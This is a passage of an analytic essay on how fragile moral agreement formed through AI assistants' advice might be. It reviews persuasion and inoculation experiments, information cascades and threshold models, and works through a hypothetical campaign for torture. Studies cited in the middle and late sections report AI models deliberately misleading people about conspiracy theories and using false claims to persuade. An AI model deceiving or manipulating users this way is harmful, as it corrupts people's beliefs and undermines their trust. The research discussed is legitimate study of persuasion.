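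Some of the passages attacked a belief. They told the students that modern research was beginning to cast doubt on it, and supported two arguments against it with what looked like facts. One argument against the yearly visit to the doctor was that it would turn people into hypochondriacs.

Other passages defended the belief. A supportive defence gave two arguments for it. A refutational defence described two arguments against it and answered them. McGuire likened this second kind to vaccinating someone with a weakened virus, and psychologists now call it inoculation. The defences worked about equally well whether students read them before or after the attack, so the averages below, from McGuire's experiment, combine both orders.

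| Defence | No attack | Attack using arguments the defence had answered | Attack using new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | – | 9.9 |
| Supportive only | 13.5 | – | 10.5 |
| Refutational only | 11.3 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| Both | 12.6 | 11.9 | 11.5 |

After a few minutes' reading, students who had no defence rated a belief they had probably held since childhood 2.5 points lower, a drop of about 18% of the scale's length.

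The supportive defence produced the most confident believers when no attack followed. After an attack, they scored only about half a point above students who had read no defence, a difference that could be due to chance. A poll showing that nearly everyone strongly agrees with a moral view is therefore poor evidence that the agreement would survive a campaign against it.

The refutational defence gave almost complete protection against the arguments it had answered but none against new ones. Students who read both defences did much better against new arguments, avoiding about 60% of the loss. McGuire attributed this to people paying little attention to arguments for a truism, which seem to labour the obvious, until they meet an objection and see that the belief can be attacked. In earlier experiments, where the attack came two days or a week later, the refutational defence alone had protected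 people against new arguments. McGuire suggested that people need time to think of support for a belief they have never had to defend.

When an AI assistant says that torture is wrong and gives two reasons, its answer resembles the supportive defence. If McGuire's results apply to moral advice, users who read such answers would become more confident in the view without becoming much better able to hold on to it when someone argues against it.

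McGuire doubted that the results would extend to controversial beliefs. People who know they have opponents have a reason to remember the arguments for their own side, so he expected supportive defences to work better for them. He also warned against generalising to other kinds of attack, such as criticism from friends.

The students' reaction may also have been fairly reasonable. They had presumably learned what they believed from doctors, parents and teachers, and then they read in an equally authoritative-sounding passage that research contradicted these beliefs. They could not know that McGuire had prepared the attacks as propaganda, without regard for the evidence. The attack on yearly chest X-rays was even roughly right, since doctors no longer recommend them for healthy people. The experiment shows that truisms are easy to weaken, but McGuire didn't test whether the students would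 have given way to an argument they could see was bad.

### The replication

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated a companion experiment by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, in which the attacks used the same arguments that the refutational defence had answered. The 679 participants, all students in the Netherlands, rated two beliefs: that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind almost without exception, and that it is very important to invest in education. Before the first rating, one group read supportive defences, another read refutational defences and a third read nothing. Two to seven days later, everyone read attacks on both beliefs and rated the beliefs again.

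Belief fell by 2.22 points with no defence, 2.40 with the supportive defence and 1.40 with the refutational one. The supportive defence, which gave arguments on only one side, offered no protection. About a quarter of the refutational defence's advantage over no defence came from that group starting with slightly weaker belief, perhaps because reading the objections had already made them a little less sure. For antibiotics alone, the refutational defence was not detectably better than no defence. Fransen and colleagues had reused McGuire's original texts on that subject, and the sixty-year-old arguments may not have been very convincing.

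The attacks weakened the beliefs without reversing them. On the study's scale, scores from 13 to 15 meant "definitely true" and scores from 10 to 12 meant "probably true". The average score of the group with no defence fell from 13.1 to 10.9, so students in it still thought, on average, that the beliefs were probably true.

Some students may have moved much further than the average. In the same group, belief in the importance of investing in education fell from 13.9 to 10.8, and scores were about twice as spread out after the attack. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly three in ten students finished below "probably true", and about 6% had come to think the belief false. Even if 6% of a society changed sides, a very large majority would still agree.

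Becoming less certain of a belief can still matter if acting on it requires sacrifice. A policeman who now thinks torture is only probably wrong may decide that his superiors know better.

These experiments used a single attack, but a real campaign would go on for weeks. Fransen and colleagues suspect that repeated attacks would do more damage. In *Can Inoculation Withstand Multiple Attacks?*, Ivanov, Pfau and Parker exposed 433 people to more than one attack on attitudes they already held. Refutational messages protected those attitudes less well after an additional attack, but still better than supportive messages or no message.

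Truisms can also lose support without an experimenter attacking them. When Fransen and colleagues tested McGuire's four original beliefs on 56 students, none scored high enough to still count as a truism. In the main study, the researchers excluded 188 students who scored below 10 on antibiotics or education at the first rating. The results therefore describe people who began in strong agreement, as most people would in a moral consensus.

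### Attacking the value of equality

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that values are truisms, which nearly everyone accepts and few people ever question. They suspected that people could defend equality no better than toothbrushing, even though people care more about equality.

Maio and Olson asked participants to analyse why they held particular values, and their ratings of the values changed. If people already had good reasons for a value, thinking about those reasons should have left it much as it was. In a second experiment, the ratings changed only when the researchers had not supplied any reasons. Nobody argued against the values in either experiment, so asking for reasons was enough to change the ratings, presumably because people had to work out their reasons on the spot and found that these didn't quite match how strongly they felt.

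This supports Mill's claim that people who never hear a view disputed don't know the grounds for it. It also means that a chatbot could change users' values just by asking users to explain them. Mill would probably have approved, since he admired Socrates for questioning people in much the same way.

Maio later wrote a two-page attack on equality, using topical examples such as hiring quotas. In *Values with Greg Maio*, an episode of the podcast Opinion Science, he said he had expected people to resist it because they are so attached to the value, even if they struggle to justify it. He recalled that the attack moved ratings by roughly 30% to 50% of the scale, though he said he could not remember the exact numbers. Even the lower figure is well above the 18% that McGuire's students moved on health.

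*The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003) describes experiments that also tested defences. Some participants first wrote arguments for equality, and others wrote answers to arguments against it. Both groups were less persuaded by the attack than people who had written nothing. In a second experiment, people resisted best if they had both written answers themselves and read a prepared defence. The defences worked by leading people to argue against the attack in their minds.

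A supportive defence therefore protected belief in equality, although it had failed to protect health truisms. One possible reason is that people wrote the arguments themselves, whereas McGuire's students read them. Another is that people know equality is contested, in which case McGuire's theory predicts that supporting arguments will help. The experiments cannot separate these explanations. If writing the arguments made the difference, users who worked out their own reasons before consulting an assistant would be more likely to keep their views under attack than users who read the same reasons on a screen. That would fit Hills's view that moral understanding takes practice.

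The size of the effect on equality doesn't show that the belief was brittle. Someone who had rated equality as supremely important might read about an employer who turned down the best candidate to fill a hiring quota, and reasonably decide that equality has to be weighed against fairness to individuals. As in McGuire's experiment, nobody tested an obviously bad argument for comparison.

Maio also described later research by others in which changing a value changed people's attitudes on a range of related issues. Attacking the value sometimes changed an attitude more easily than attacking the attitude directly. The campaigners in the torture example might therefore get further by attacking the idea that everyone has rights than by defending torture.

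### Moral views that hold without reasons

In January 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. The committee did not discuss the petition's arguments that the law was discriminatory and broke the European Convention on Human Rights. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the episode to introduce moral dumbfounding, in which people maintain a moral judgement although they can't give a reason for it. If dumbfounding is common, some undisputed moral views are very hard to shift, as Mill acknowledged when he wrote about prejudices immune to argument.

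The idea comes from an unpublished study by Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues in 2000, with only 30 participants. Participants read about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer played devil's advocate, reminding participants who mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage that the story ruled these out. The share of participants who said what the pair did was acceptable rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. Most of the others kept condemning it, and many said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong.

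Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that these people had reasons all along. In their three studies, participants tended to doubt that the sexual relationship was harmless, even though the story said it was. Someone with this doubt may politely drop the point when an interviewer insists that nobody was hurt. Others may have thought that incest is wrong in itself, which is also a reason. After accounting for these beliefs, Royzman and colleagues estimated that almost no one was truly dumbfounded.

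McHugh and colleagues reply that Royzman's criteria wrongly excluded half of the people who should have counted as dumbfounded. They used the method in China, India and a group of countries mostly in the Middle East and North Africa. Participants judged four stories, read three counterarguments to each judgement, and judged again. The researchers counted people as dumbfounded only if they chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". About half of the 181 Indian participants did so at least once, as did half of the 42 Chinese participants who read all four stories. For any single story the share was much lower, between 11% and 26% in India. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) had earlier reported rates between 16% and 32% in its third study, depending on the group and the measure.

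These people's judgements hardly changed, whether or not they had reasons for them. In one story, a laboratory assistant takes home flesh from a corpse that is about to be thrown away and eats it. Among the Indian participants, 144 thought this was wrong before the counterarguments and 145 thought so afterwards. Average ratings did not change detectably for any story in either the Chinese or the Indian sample.

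If Haidt is right, these results are a serious counterexample to the third premise, because views with no grounds behind them withstood a direct challenge. They are a weaker counterexample if Royzman is right that the participants had grounds and only failed to defend them in the interview. Even then, they count against the premise, because the beliefs survived although their holders lost the argument.

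*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* offers an explanation of why a taboo can be stable because nobody discusses it. According to this theory, people learn to call something wrong much as they learn to call an animal a dog, by doing it repeatedly. Whenever a taboo subject comes up, someone expresses disgust and the conversation moves on. Each time, this strengthens the judgement without giving anyone a chance to learn the reasons for it.

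In the study by McHugh and colleagues, how much people changed their minds depended on the story. In a less shocking one, a man promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, and then doesn't. Of the roughly 225 people who answered in the mainly Middle Eastern and North African sample, 75 thought this was wrong before the counterarguments and only 47 afterwards. The same people barely changed their minds about a family that cooked and ate its dog after a car had killed it.

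The counterarguments in these studies also differed from McGuire's attacks. They addressed common reasons for condemning an act whose details people already knew, whereas McGuire's attacks presented what seemed to be new evidence. Someone may lose every reason for a view and still see no reason to adopt the opposite one. The campaigners for torture would offer such a reason by claiming that torture would save hundreds of lives.

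### Conviction, and reasons for the opposite view

Views that people regard as central to who they are may also be hard to move. The psychologist Linda Skitka and others study moral conviction, the sense that one's position on an issue is a matter of fundamental right and wrong. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* describes strong moral convictions as surprisingly resistant to social influence, and suggests that people feel they would no longer be themselves if they gave up a moral belief. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* reports that majorities seem to have more trouble shifting moral norms than other opinions, although in one experiment people still went along with the majority on moral dilemmas.

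Convictions may last partly because people avoid whatever might challenge them. A 2025 review, *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, links such avoidance to rigid thinking and an unwillingness to compromise. McGuire also thought people avoid counterarguments, but he expected them to be vulnerable once they could no longer do so. Both accounts could be right if avoidance protects a view in ordinary life, when people can turn off the television, but fails in a crisis, when everyone is talking about the same thing.

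A moral view someone has just taken from an assistant may not be a conviction in this sense. If it has no connection to what the person feels and wants, as Howell feared, it lacks what makes convictions hard to change. It could become a conviction later, for example if the person gave something up for it or defended it to a friend.

People may also be less attached to their stated moral opinions than the work on conviction suggests. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper questionnaire about moral principles and moral issues then in the news. Using a magic trick, they secretly reversed two statements, so that people who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When the researchers went through the answers with participants, 69% missed at least one of the two changes. Many then gave clear and coherent arguments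 for the view they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched answer "choice blindness". Some people may have trusted their pen marks, assumed they had misread the statement the first time, and tried to make sense of the marked answer. Nobody argued against the participants' views, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an argument would have changed their minds. But it does show that people can defend a moral opinion with reasons that didn't lead them to it. A user who can explain why an assistant's answer is right might have defended the opposite answer just as fluently. To find out whether someone understands a moral view, a researcher would have to ask them what is wrong with the case for the other side.

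### Attacks on beliefs that came from an AI

No published experiment, including the one by Lyu and colleagues, seems to have attacked moral views that people had taken from an AI.

The closest evidence concerns conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. In the first study, 1,092 people then discussed the theory with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had stripped of nearly all its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model's arguments supported the theory and fell by 12.1 when they opposed it.

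The people whose belief had risen then had a second conversation. They learned that the AI had misled them, and another copy of the model answered its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The ordinary version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, produced a similar pattern in 814 people, as belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4. One participant in that study was 49% sure that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their certainty rose to 99% after the first conversation and dropped to 10% after the second.

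These beliefs were easy to undo, but an open-minded person should give up a false belief after hearing an accurate correction. The premise concerns the opposite case, in which someone takes a true view from an AI and then meets a false argument against it. Costello and colleagues did not test this, though they could have had a second AI try to revive the theories in people the first had persuaded to doubt them.

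The correction also began by revealing that the first AI had lied. Anyone who believed a claim only because the AI had made it would then have had no reason left to believe it. A campaign against a moral consensus would have no such revelation to use, although it might try to discredit the assistants, for example by claiming that their makers had a political motive.

Costello and colleagues did find some signs that accuracy matters. Arguments against the theories produced very large changes more often than arguments for them, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7%. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories but stayed roughly as effective at arguing against them. But this seems to be mainly because the model had less evidence to use. When it could invent evidence, people rated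 its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them.

The participants were all unsure at the start, and both conversations took place in the same session. The study is therefore most informative about questions on which people have no settled view, where the most recent persuasive conversation may decide what they think. Many of the moral questions people ask an assistant are probably of this kind, since someone who is already sure has less reason to ask.

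In a direct test, researchers would use AI advice to lead people to a moral view, then attack that view some weeks later with either a good argument or a poor one. They would also need comparison groups who had reached the same view by asking a friend or thinking it through, to tell whether AI advice produces weaker beliefs than those methods do.

### Which moral views are likely to be brittle

The third premise is probably true of some moral views and false of others. There is evidence that undisputed beliefs about health, and belief in equality as an abstract value, weaken quickly when attacked. Most of the evidence that undisputed beliefs withstand attack comes from taboos against particular acts that disgust people and from views that people regard as part of themselves.

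People are most likely to give up views that they adopted recently, have never had to apply, and do not feel strongly about. Suppose assistants persuade most people that parents should not choose embryos for height. Few of these people know anyone who has done it, and the idea does not disgust them. A film about a happy, tall family and a claim that tall children do better at school might change many of their minds. If the same assistants told people that it is wrong to eat a dead pet, a film would be unlikely to change their minds, even if the assistants' reasons were poor.

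A moral view is also easier to attack if people hold it because of a factual claim they cannot check. An assistant might tell its users that torture is wrong mainly because prisoners will say anything to stop the pain, which makes the information useless. That is a reasonable point, but users who rely on it are in the same position as McGuire's students. One report of a successful interrogation, true or false, removes their main reason for opposing torture. It would not do so for someone who opposes torture because of what it does to the prisoner.

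Most people's opposition to torture did not come from an AI assistant. They find torture horrible, and some hold their opposition as a moral conviction, so it would probably survive attack better than a view about embryos. When AI advice repeats what people already feel strongly about, that feeling keeps their agreement stable. AI-formed agreement is most likely to give way on new questions, where people have no such feeling to support it.

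People on both sides of the euthanasia debate know that many others disagree with them, and by McGuire's reasoning this gives them a motive to remember their arguments. If AI assistants gradually brought nearly everyone to the same view, that motive would weaken. People who grew up after the disagreement ended would hold the view as a truism, and might be easier to talk out of it than their parents were during the debate.

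## How a whole population's agreement can fail at once

The fourth premise is that brittle individual views make collective agreement fragile. Whether that is true depends on how one person's change of mind is linked to another's. People may have taken their view from the same source, be copying one another, or be waiting for others to move first.

### Opinions that share a source

A thousand people who agree provide less evidence than they seem to if they all got their opinion from the same place. The effective number of independent opinions among them is

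n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between two people's opinions. It is 0 if the opinions are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The formula comes from asking how much an average varies by chance. The average of n independent estimates, each with variance v, has variance v / n. If the estimates are correlated, their average has the larger variance v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The effective number is how many independent estimates would give an average that varied just as much.

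For 1,000 people, the effective number is about 10 if the correlation r is 0.1 and about 2 if r is 0.5. Adding more people hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1 / r. With a correlation of 0.1, even a million people count as about 10. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) notes that such a limit applies even to infinitely many signals.

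Correlation also affects the risk of collapse. In the earlier example, each person had a 10% chance of giving up the view that torture is wrong, and people either all decided independently or all followed one assistant. Real populations would fall in between. Suppose 71% of people do whatever an assistant advises, and its advice has a 10% chance of changing. The rest decide for themselves, each with the same 10% risk. The average correlation between two people's decisions is then 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. Nine times out of ten, the advice stays the same and only about 3% of people change sides, but one time in ten it changes and about 74% do. If only 32% follow the assistant, the correlation is about 0.1, and a change in its advice leads about 39% of people to change sides, so the view keeps its majority.

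Agreement among people who share a source can also fail all at once without any change in the source's advice. This can happen if the source gave them all the same main reason for their view and a widely believed report then discredits that reason.

Consulting assistants from different companies may add little independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer was wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' mistakes was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect less than one such case. The human annotators' mistakes were also correlated, but less strongly. In *SynthAVE* (2026),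 a project on labelling products for online shops, 21 AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation between mistakes was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families, so switching companies helped somewhat.

Those tasks had accepted answers. Van Nuenen's earlier study with Sachdeva found low agreement between models on everyday moral dilemmas, so the correlation there may be lower. It is probably higher on topics such as torture, where most developers would want the same answer.

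People seem to make little allowance for shared sources. In four experiments reported in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion many people drew from a single source as in one that rested on several independent sources. Someone who hears the same moral view from a colleague, a sister and a neighbour may count three independent opinions when all three people asked the same chatbot.

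### Copying people who are copying others

People can also end up relying on very little evidence because they copy those who decided before them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen even if everyone reasons perfectly.

Suppose the people of a town decide one at a time whether to sign a petition against choosing embryos for height. Each has a private hunch about whether the practice is wrong, and these hunches are right 70% of the time. People can see who signed before them but not why. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own hunch. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) uses the same rule.

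The first person follows her hunch. So does the second, because a hunch against signing would only cancel out the first person's hunch in favour. If both sign, the third person signs whatever his own hunch is, because he knows of two hunches in favour, which outweigh his. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's signature, because he would have signed anyway. She is therefore in the same position as he was, so she signs too, and so does the rest of the town.

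We can measure the strength of this agreement in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a view is right, because independent pieces of evidence then add up. One hunch adds ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Two add about 1.69, which corresponds to an 84% chance of being right. After 1,000 signatures the total is still 1.69. If all 1,000 people had instead revealed their hunches, and 700 had been in favour, the total would have been about 339.

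Then a medical ethics committee, which is right about such questions 90% of the time, announces that choosing embryos for height is fine. Its opinion has a weight of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20, more than the signatures' combined 1.69. The balance is now about 0.5 against the petition, which lowers the chance that the petition is right from 84% to 38%.

The committee's opinion does not decide the matter for everyone, since a hunch worth 0.85 can still outweigh a balance of 0.50. The next person therefore follows her own hunch, and if it is against signing, everyone after her declines. Even if the practice is wrong and the committee has made one of its rare mistakes, the town has about a two in five chance of refusing to sign.

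Agreement is more fragile in Bikhchandani and colleagues' own version, because people who are torn toss a coin. The second signature might come from a coin toss, so the two together are worth only 1.12. A public source that is right 60% of the time, less reliable than any one person's hunch, can then get people to use their own hunches again. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible real case involving 84 farmers in a New Mexico village. The share growing a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse.

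Everyone in this model responds sensibly to the evidence they have, and nobody's belief is brittle in the sense of giving way to bad arguments. But there is very little evidence, so the population's agreement can be fragile even if its members are not gullible, which is more than the fourth premise claims.

The collapse might also do some good. In the model each person decides only once, but if all 1,000 signers could reconsider at the same time after the committee's announcement, each would consult the hunch they had ignored. If the practice is wrong, about 300 would withdraw and 700 would stay, and that split would be far better evidence than the original petition.

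A few people who think for themselves can provide some of that evidence earlier. Peres and his co-authors added to the model people who ignore everyone else and act on their own information. With hunches that are right 70% of the time, their formula for the best rate of learning gives about 110 such people among the first 1,000, but only about 280 among the first million. Enough of them will depart from a wrong agreement for others to notice, so when departures are rare, people have a reason to trust the agreement. On this model, a large population can correct its mistakes even if nearly everyone copies, whereas Mill wanted everyone to test their opinions.

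Real people may be harder to move than the people in the model. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) reviews growing evidence that people who learn from others don't properly account for overlap in what the others know. Someone who took ten signatures for ten separate hunches would put the evidence at 8.5 and ignore the committee. This mistake would make a thinly supported agreement last longer. It could also speed up the collapse, because if ten people withdrew by copying one another, each would seem to have made a separate discovery.

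People who ask an assistant in private are closer to the case in the cascade model where everyone follows one better-informed person than to a queue of people watching each other. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, their agreement adds 2.20 to the log-odds that the answer is right, however many people join it, and one equally reliable source on the other side cancels it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the younger ones could not simply follow their elders. A user could take the same precaution by writing down an answer before asking the assistant.

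An assistant can even copy its users, if its developer trains it on what they now believe. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who repeatedly average the opinions of those around them with an AI system's output, while the system keeps updating towards a weighted average of their opinions. Everyone in the model ends up with the same belief. If the system updates too quickly, no choice of weights reliably makes that belief more accurate across a range of plausible societies, because the system keeps learning from opinions it has already shaped. Several systems, each drawing on a smaller group or a particular topic, do better. The model has no new evidence after the start, so it shows how accurate the shared belief would be, not how well it would withstand an attack.

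### Waiting for others to move

Sometimes people know what they think but act only when enough others have acted. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they will join in. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join in and the riot would end there.

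The same thing could happen to an agreement about torture. If thresholds run from 0 to 99, one man who says at work that the prisoner deserves to be tortured could start a chain that ends with everyone agreeing with him, though in an almost identical workplace he would be the only one.

The average threshold is not enough to predict how many people will take part. In Granovetter's model, the share of people taking part at each step equals the share whose thresholds were met by the previous step. For 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around 25, the model gives about 4 participants if the standard deviation is 12 and all 100 if it is 13. McGuire and later researchers mostly reported how far an attack lowered belief on average, but two societies with the same average could differ in whether their agreement survived.

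Granovetter argues that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. Two crowds of 100 people may differ in only one person, yet one erupts into a riot involving everyone while the other produces a single broken window. The riot looks like the work of 100 radicals, and the broken window like that of one troublemaker.

### Hidden dissent and shallow belief

Thresholds are especially useful for understanding people who hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly professing, under social pressure, a view one privately rejects. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models how people choose which side to support in public. They weigh how others will treat them, which depends on how many people are on each side, and the discomfort of going against their own convictions. The more someone dislikes the official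 view, the fewer people they need on their side before they speak out.

In one of Kuran's examples, everyone publicly supports the government. If people expect the opposition to get less than 20% support, its support falls back to zero, but if they expect more, it grows until everyone has joined. In another example, a fifth of the population is wholly on the opposition's side, but all of them stay silent because nobody else has spoken. A rumour about how many others agree with them could be enough to end their silence.

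Such a society looks calm from outside. A CIA study in September 1977 found Iran stable and its Shah secure, but he fled 16 months later. Kuran notes that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, had privately doubted that it would succeed. Kuran later applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe.

Hidden dissenters already think the official view is wrong, and need only see that others agree before they say so. A person whose belief is sincere but shallow, such as someone who opposes torture because an assistant said it was wrong, has no secret opinion to reveal. If ten neighbours change sides, she might still change her mind, if she takes their change as evidence. Granovetter allows for thresholds of this kind too, since some people believe a rumour only after hearing it several times. But an argument or a denial can stop a rumour, whereas it would do little to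 silence people who have finally admitted what they believe.

A secret ballot would help distinguish sincere agreement from agreement that people only profess in public. Suppose 95% of people say in public that torture is wrong, but only 70% say so anonymously. About a quarter of the population is hiding its view, and the agreement could collapse without any new argument. If the anonymous figure is also 95%, people probably mean what they say, but the ballot cannot show whether they know why torture is wrong.

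An agreement formed by AI advice would probably be shallow but sincere at first, because people usually consult a chatbot alone and gain nothing by pretending to agree with it. Later, once nearly everyone opposed torture, people who doubted that view might keep quiet at work, which would fit Stephen's account of social disapproval. According to a Living Economics summary of Kuran's ideas, public opinion can also gradually change private opinion, and some private beliefs disappear as people stop hearing them. The children of silent dissenters might then sincerely hold the view their parents only pretended to hold, without having heard the objections to it.

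### An advisor that answers every objection

A person who loses a shallow belief can get it back. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, because people who took a moral view from an AI assistant can ask it again whenever someone challenges them. An assistant can answer a new objection within seconds, for millions of people at once. If enough of them ask, their agreement could be stable even though each person's belief is brittle.

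Some evidence supports this. In McGuire's experiment, defences given after the attack worked about as well as those given before it. In the study by Costello and colleagues, a second conversation with an AI more than reversed the effect of a misleading first one, though the second conversation began by revealing the deception.

An example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a campaign for torture persuades 10% of its remaining opponents each week. Without an assistant, fewer than half of the original opponents remain after seven weeks. Now suppose that each week half of those who have changed sides ask the assistant about it and change back. The share opposed to torture settles at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, and stays there for as long as the campaign lasts. On average, a person still gives up the view after about ten weeks and returns to it about two weeks later, so a large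 majority keeps opposing torture even though each person's belief is as easy to overturn as before.

The agreement does not become better supported when the assistant repeats itself. Bikhchandani and his co-authors showed that a cascade eventually settles on the right answer if new, independent public information keeps arriving. When private signals are right 75% of the time, they calculated, the chance of a correct cascade among 1,000 people rises from 81% with no public information to 86% with one release on average and 98% with ten. But an assistant that gives the same answer ten times has not provided ten independent pieces of information. If three independent committees, each right 90% of the time, agree on an answer, they add 6.6 to the log-odds that it is correct, whereas one such committee consulted three times still adds only 2.2.

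An assistant that answers new objections could do better than one that only repeats its verdict, because each good answer might teach the user something. If users remembered the answers, fewer would give up the view in later weeks, and they would gradually need less help. Their beliefs would then no longer be brittle. If they forgot the answers, or looked only at the conclusion, their agreement would still depend on the assistant.

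Moral agreement formed by an AI assistant's advice depends on the assistant remaining available, people continuing to trust it, and its answer staying the same.

### The torture campaign with and without a constant advisor

After the station bombing, the campaigners release a new video every week. In one, they tell the story of the foreign intelligence service that supposedly stopped an attack. In another, they argue that refusing to torture the prisoner makes the public responsible for the next bomb.

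Suppose first that the assistants never change. People who find a video convincing ask about it, and the assistants reply that nobody has confirmed the story and that torture could be wrong even if it sometimes worked. On the assumptions above, 83% of the population still opposes torture after six months, and a referendum to legalise it would fail. But at any given moment, one person in six has been persuaded and has not yet changed back. If police officers are like everyone else, that includes one in six of those guarding the prisoner, and one of them could torture him before asking an assistant about the video.

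Suppose instead that in the tenth week the government orders companies to block questions about interrogation until the emergency is over. The campaign continues, and within five weeks opponents of torture are a minority. People who relied on an assistant may also be worse at answering the videos themselves than people who never had one. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes research that models how reliance on AI can erode people's ability to learn. In that research, people did better when they could notice that copying the AI had failed and learn for themselves. Noticing the failure is hard in moral matters, where nothing obvious happens when an answer is wrong.

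The campaigners might also leave the assistants running and attack their reputation by claiming that the companies care more about terrorists than about victims. If this cut the share of people who return each week from 50% to 5%, the share of the population opposed to torture would eventually fall to a third. Trust could fall in many people at once. In simulations from *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), people who learned from one another came to trust AI to much the same degree. When they learned from their own experience with the AI, even extremely trusting people with many connections did not change the average. When experience counted for little and people relied on others' opinions, cautious people with many connections lowered the shared level of trust from 0.53 to 0.46. Users rarely find out whether moral advice was right, so their trust in it probably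 depends heavily on what others say.

Agreement collapses fastest when the assistants' answer changes. Suppose an update leads them to say that torture is permissible when many lives are at stake, and that each week half of those who disagree adopt the new answer, just as half of the doubters used to return to the old one. With the campaign still running, opposition to torture would fall from 83% to 38% after one week and 17% after two. People's habit of asking again, which had protected the agreement for months, would now destroy it. Only people whose assistant still gave the old answer, or who had their own reasons for it, would have much protection.

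## Pressures that could test an AI-formed consensus

The fifth premise is that something will test the consensus, since even a shallow consensus can last if nothing does. The test could be a campaign, as in the torture example. It could also come from the assistants, if a company changes their answers or if they give way to users who argue. Events could also test a moral view by requiring sacrifices from people who keep it.

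### Organised persuasion

A campaign against a moral consensus can now use AI to argue with people one at a time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the partner was a person. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

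Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, ordinary people moved the ratings by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 13. After talking to an AI, 48% of participants who had opposed the policy supported it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them and practising against it, but they still did worse than it did.

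The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. A campaign for torture could therefore support its invented story with dozens of other claims, faster than anyone could check them. An assistant defending the consensus could produce claims at the same rate, but users would struggle to tell which side was accurate.

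These effects had mostly faded when the researchers asked participants about the same policies again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

An earlier British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), followed up with people sooner and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking at that rate, only about 1% would have been left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The two studies used different models and instructions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that opinions slip back quickly at first and that a small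 part of the change lasts.

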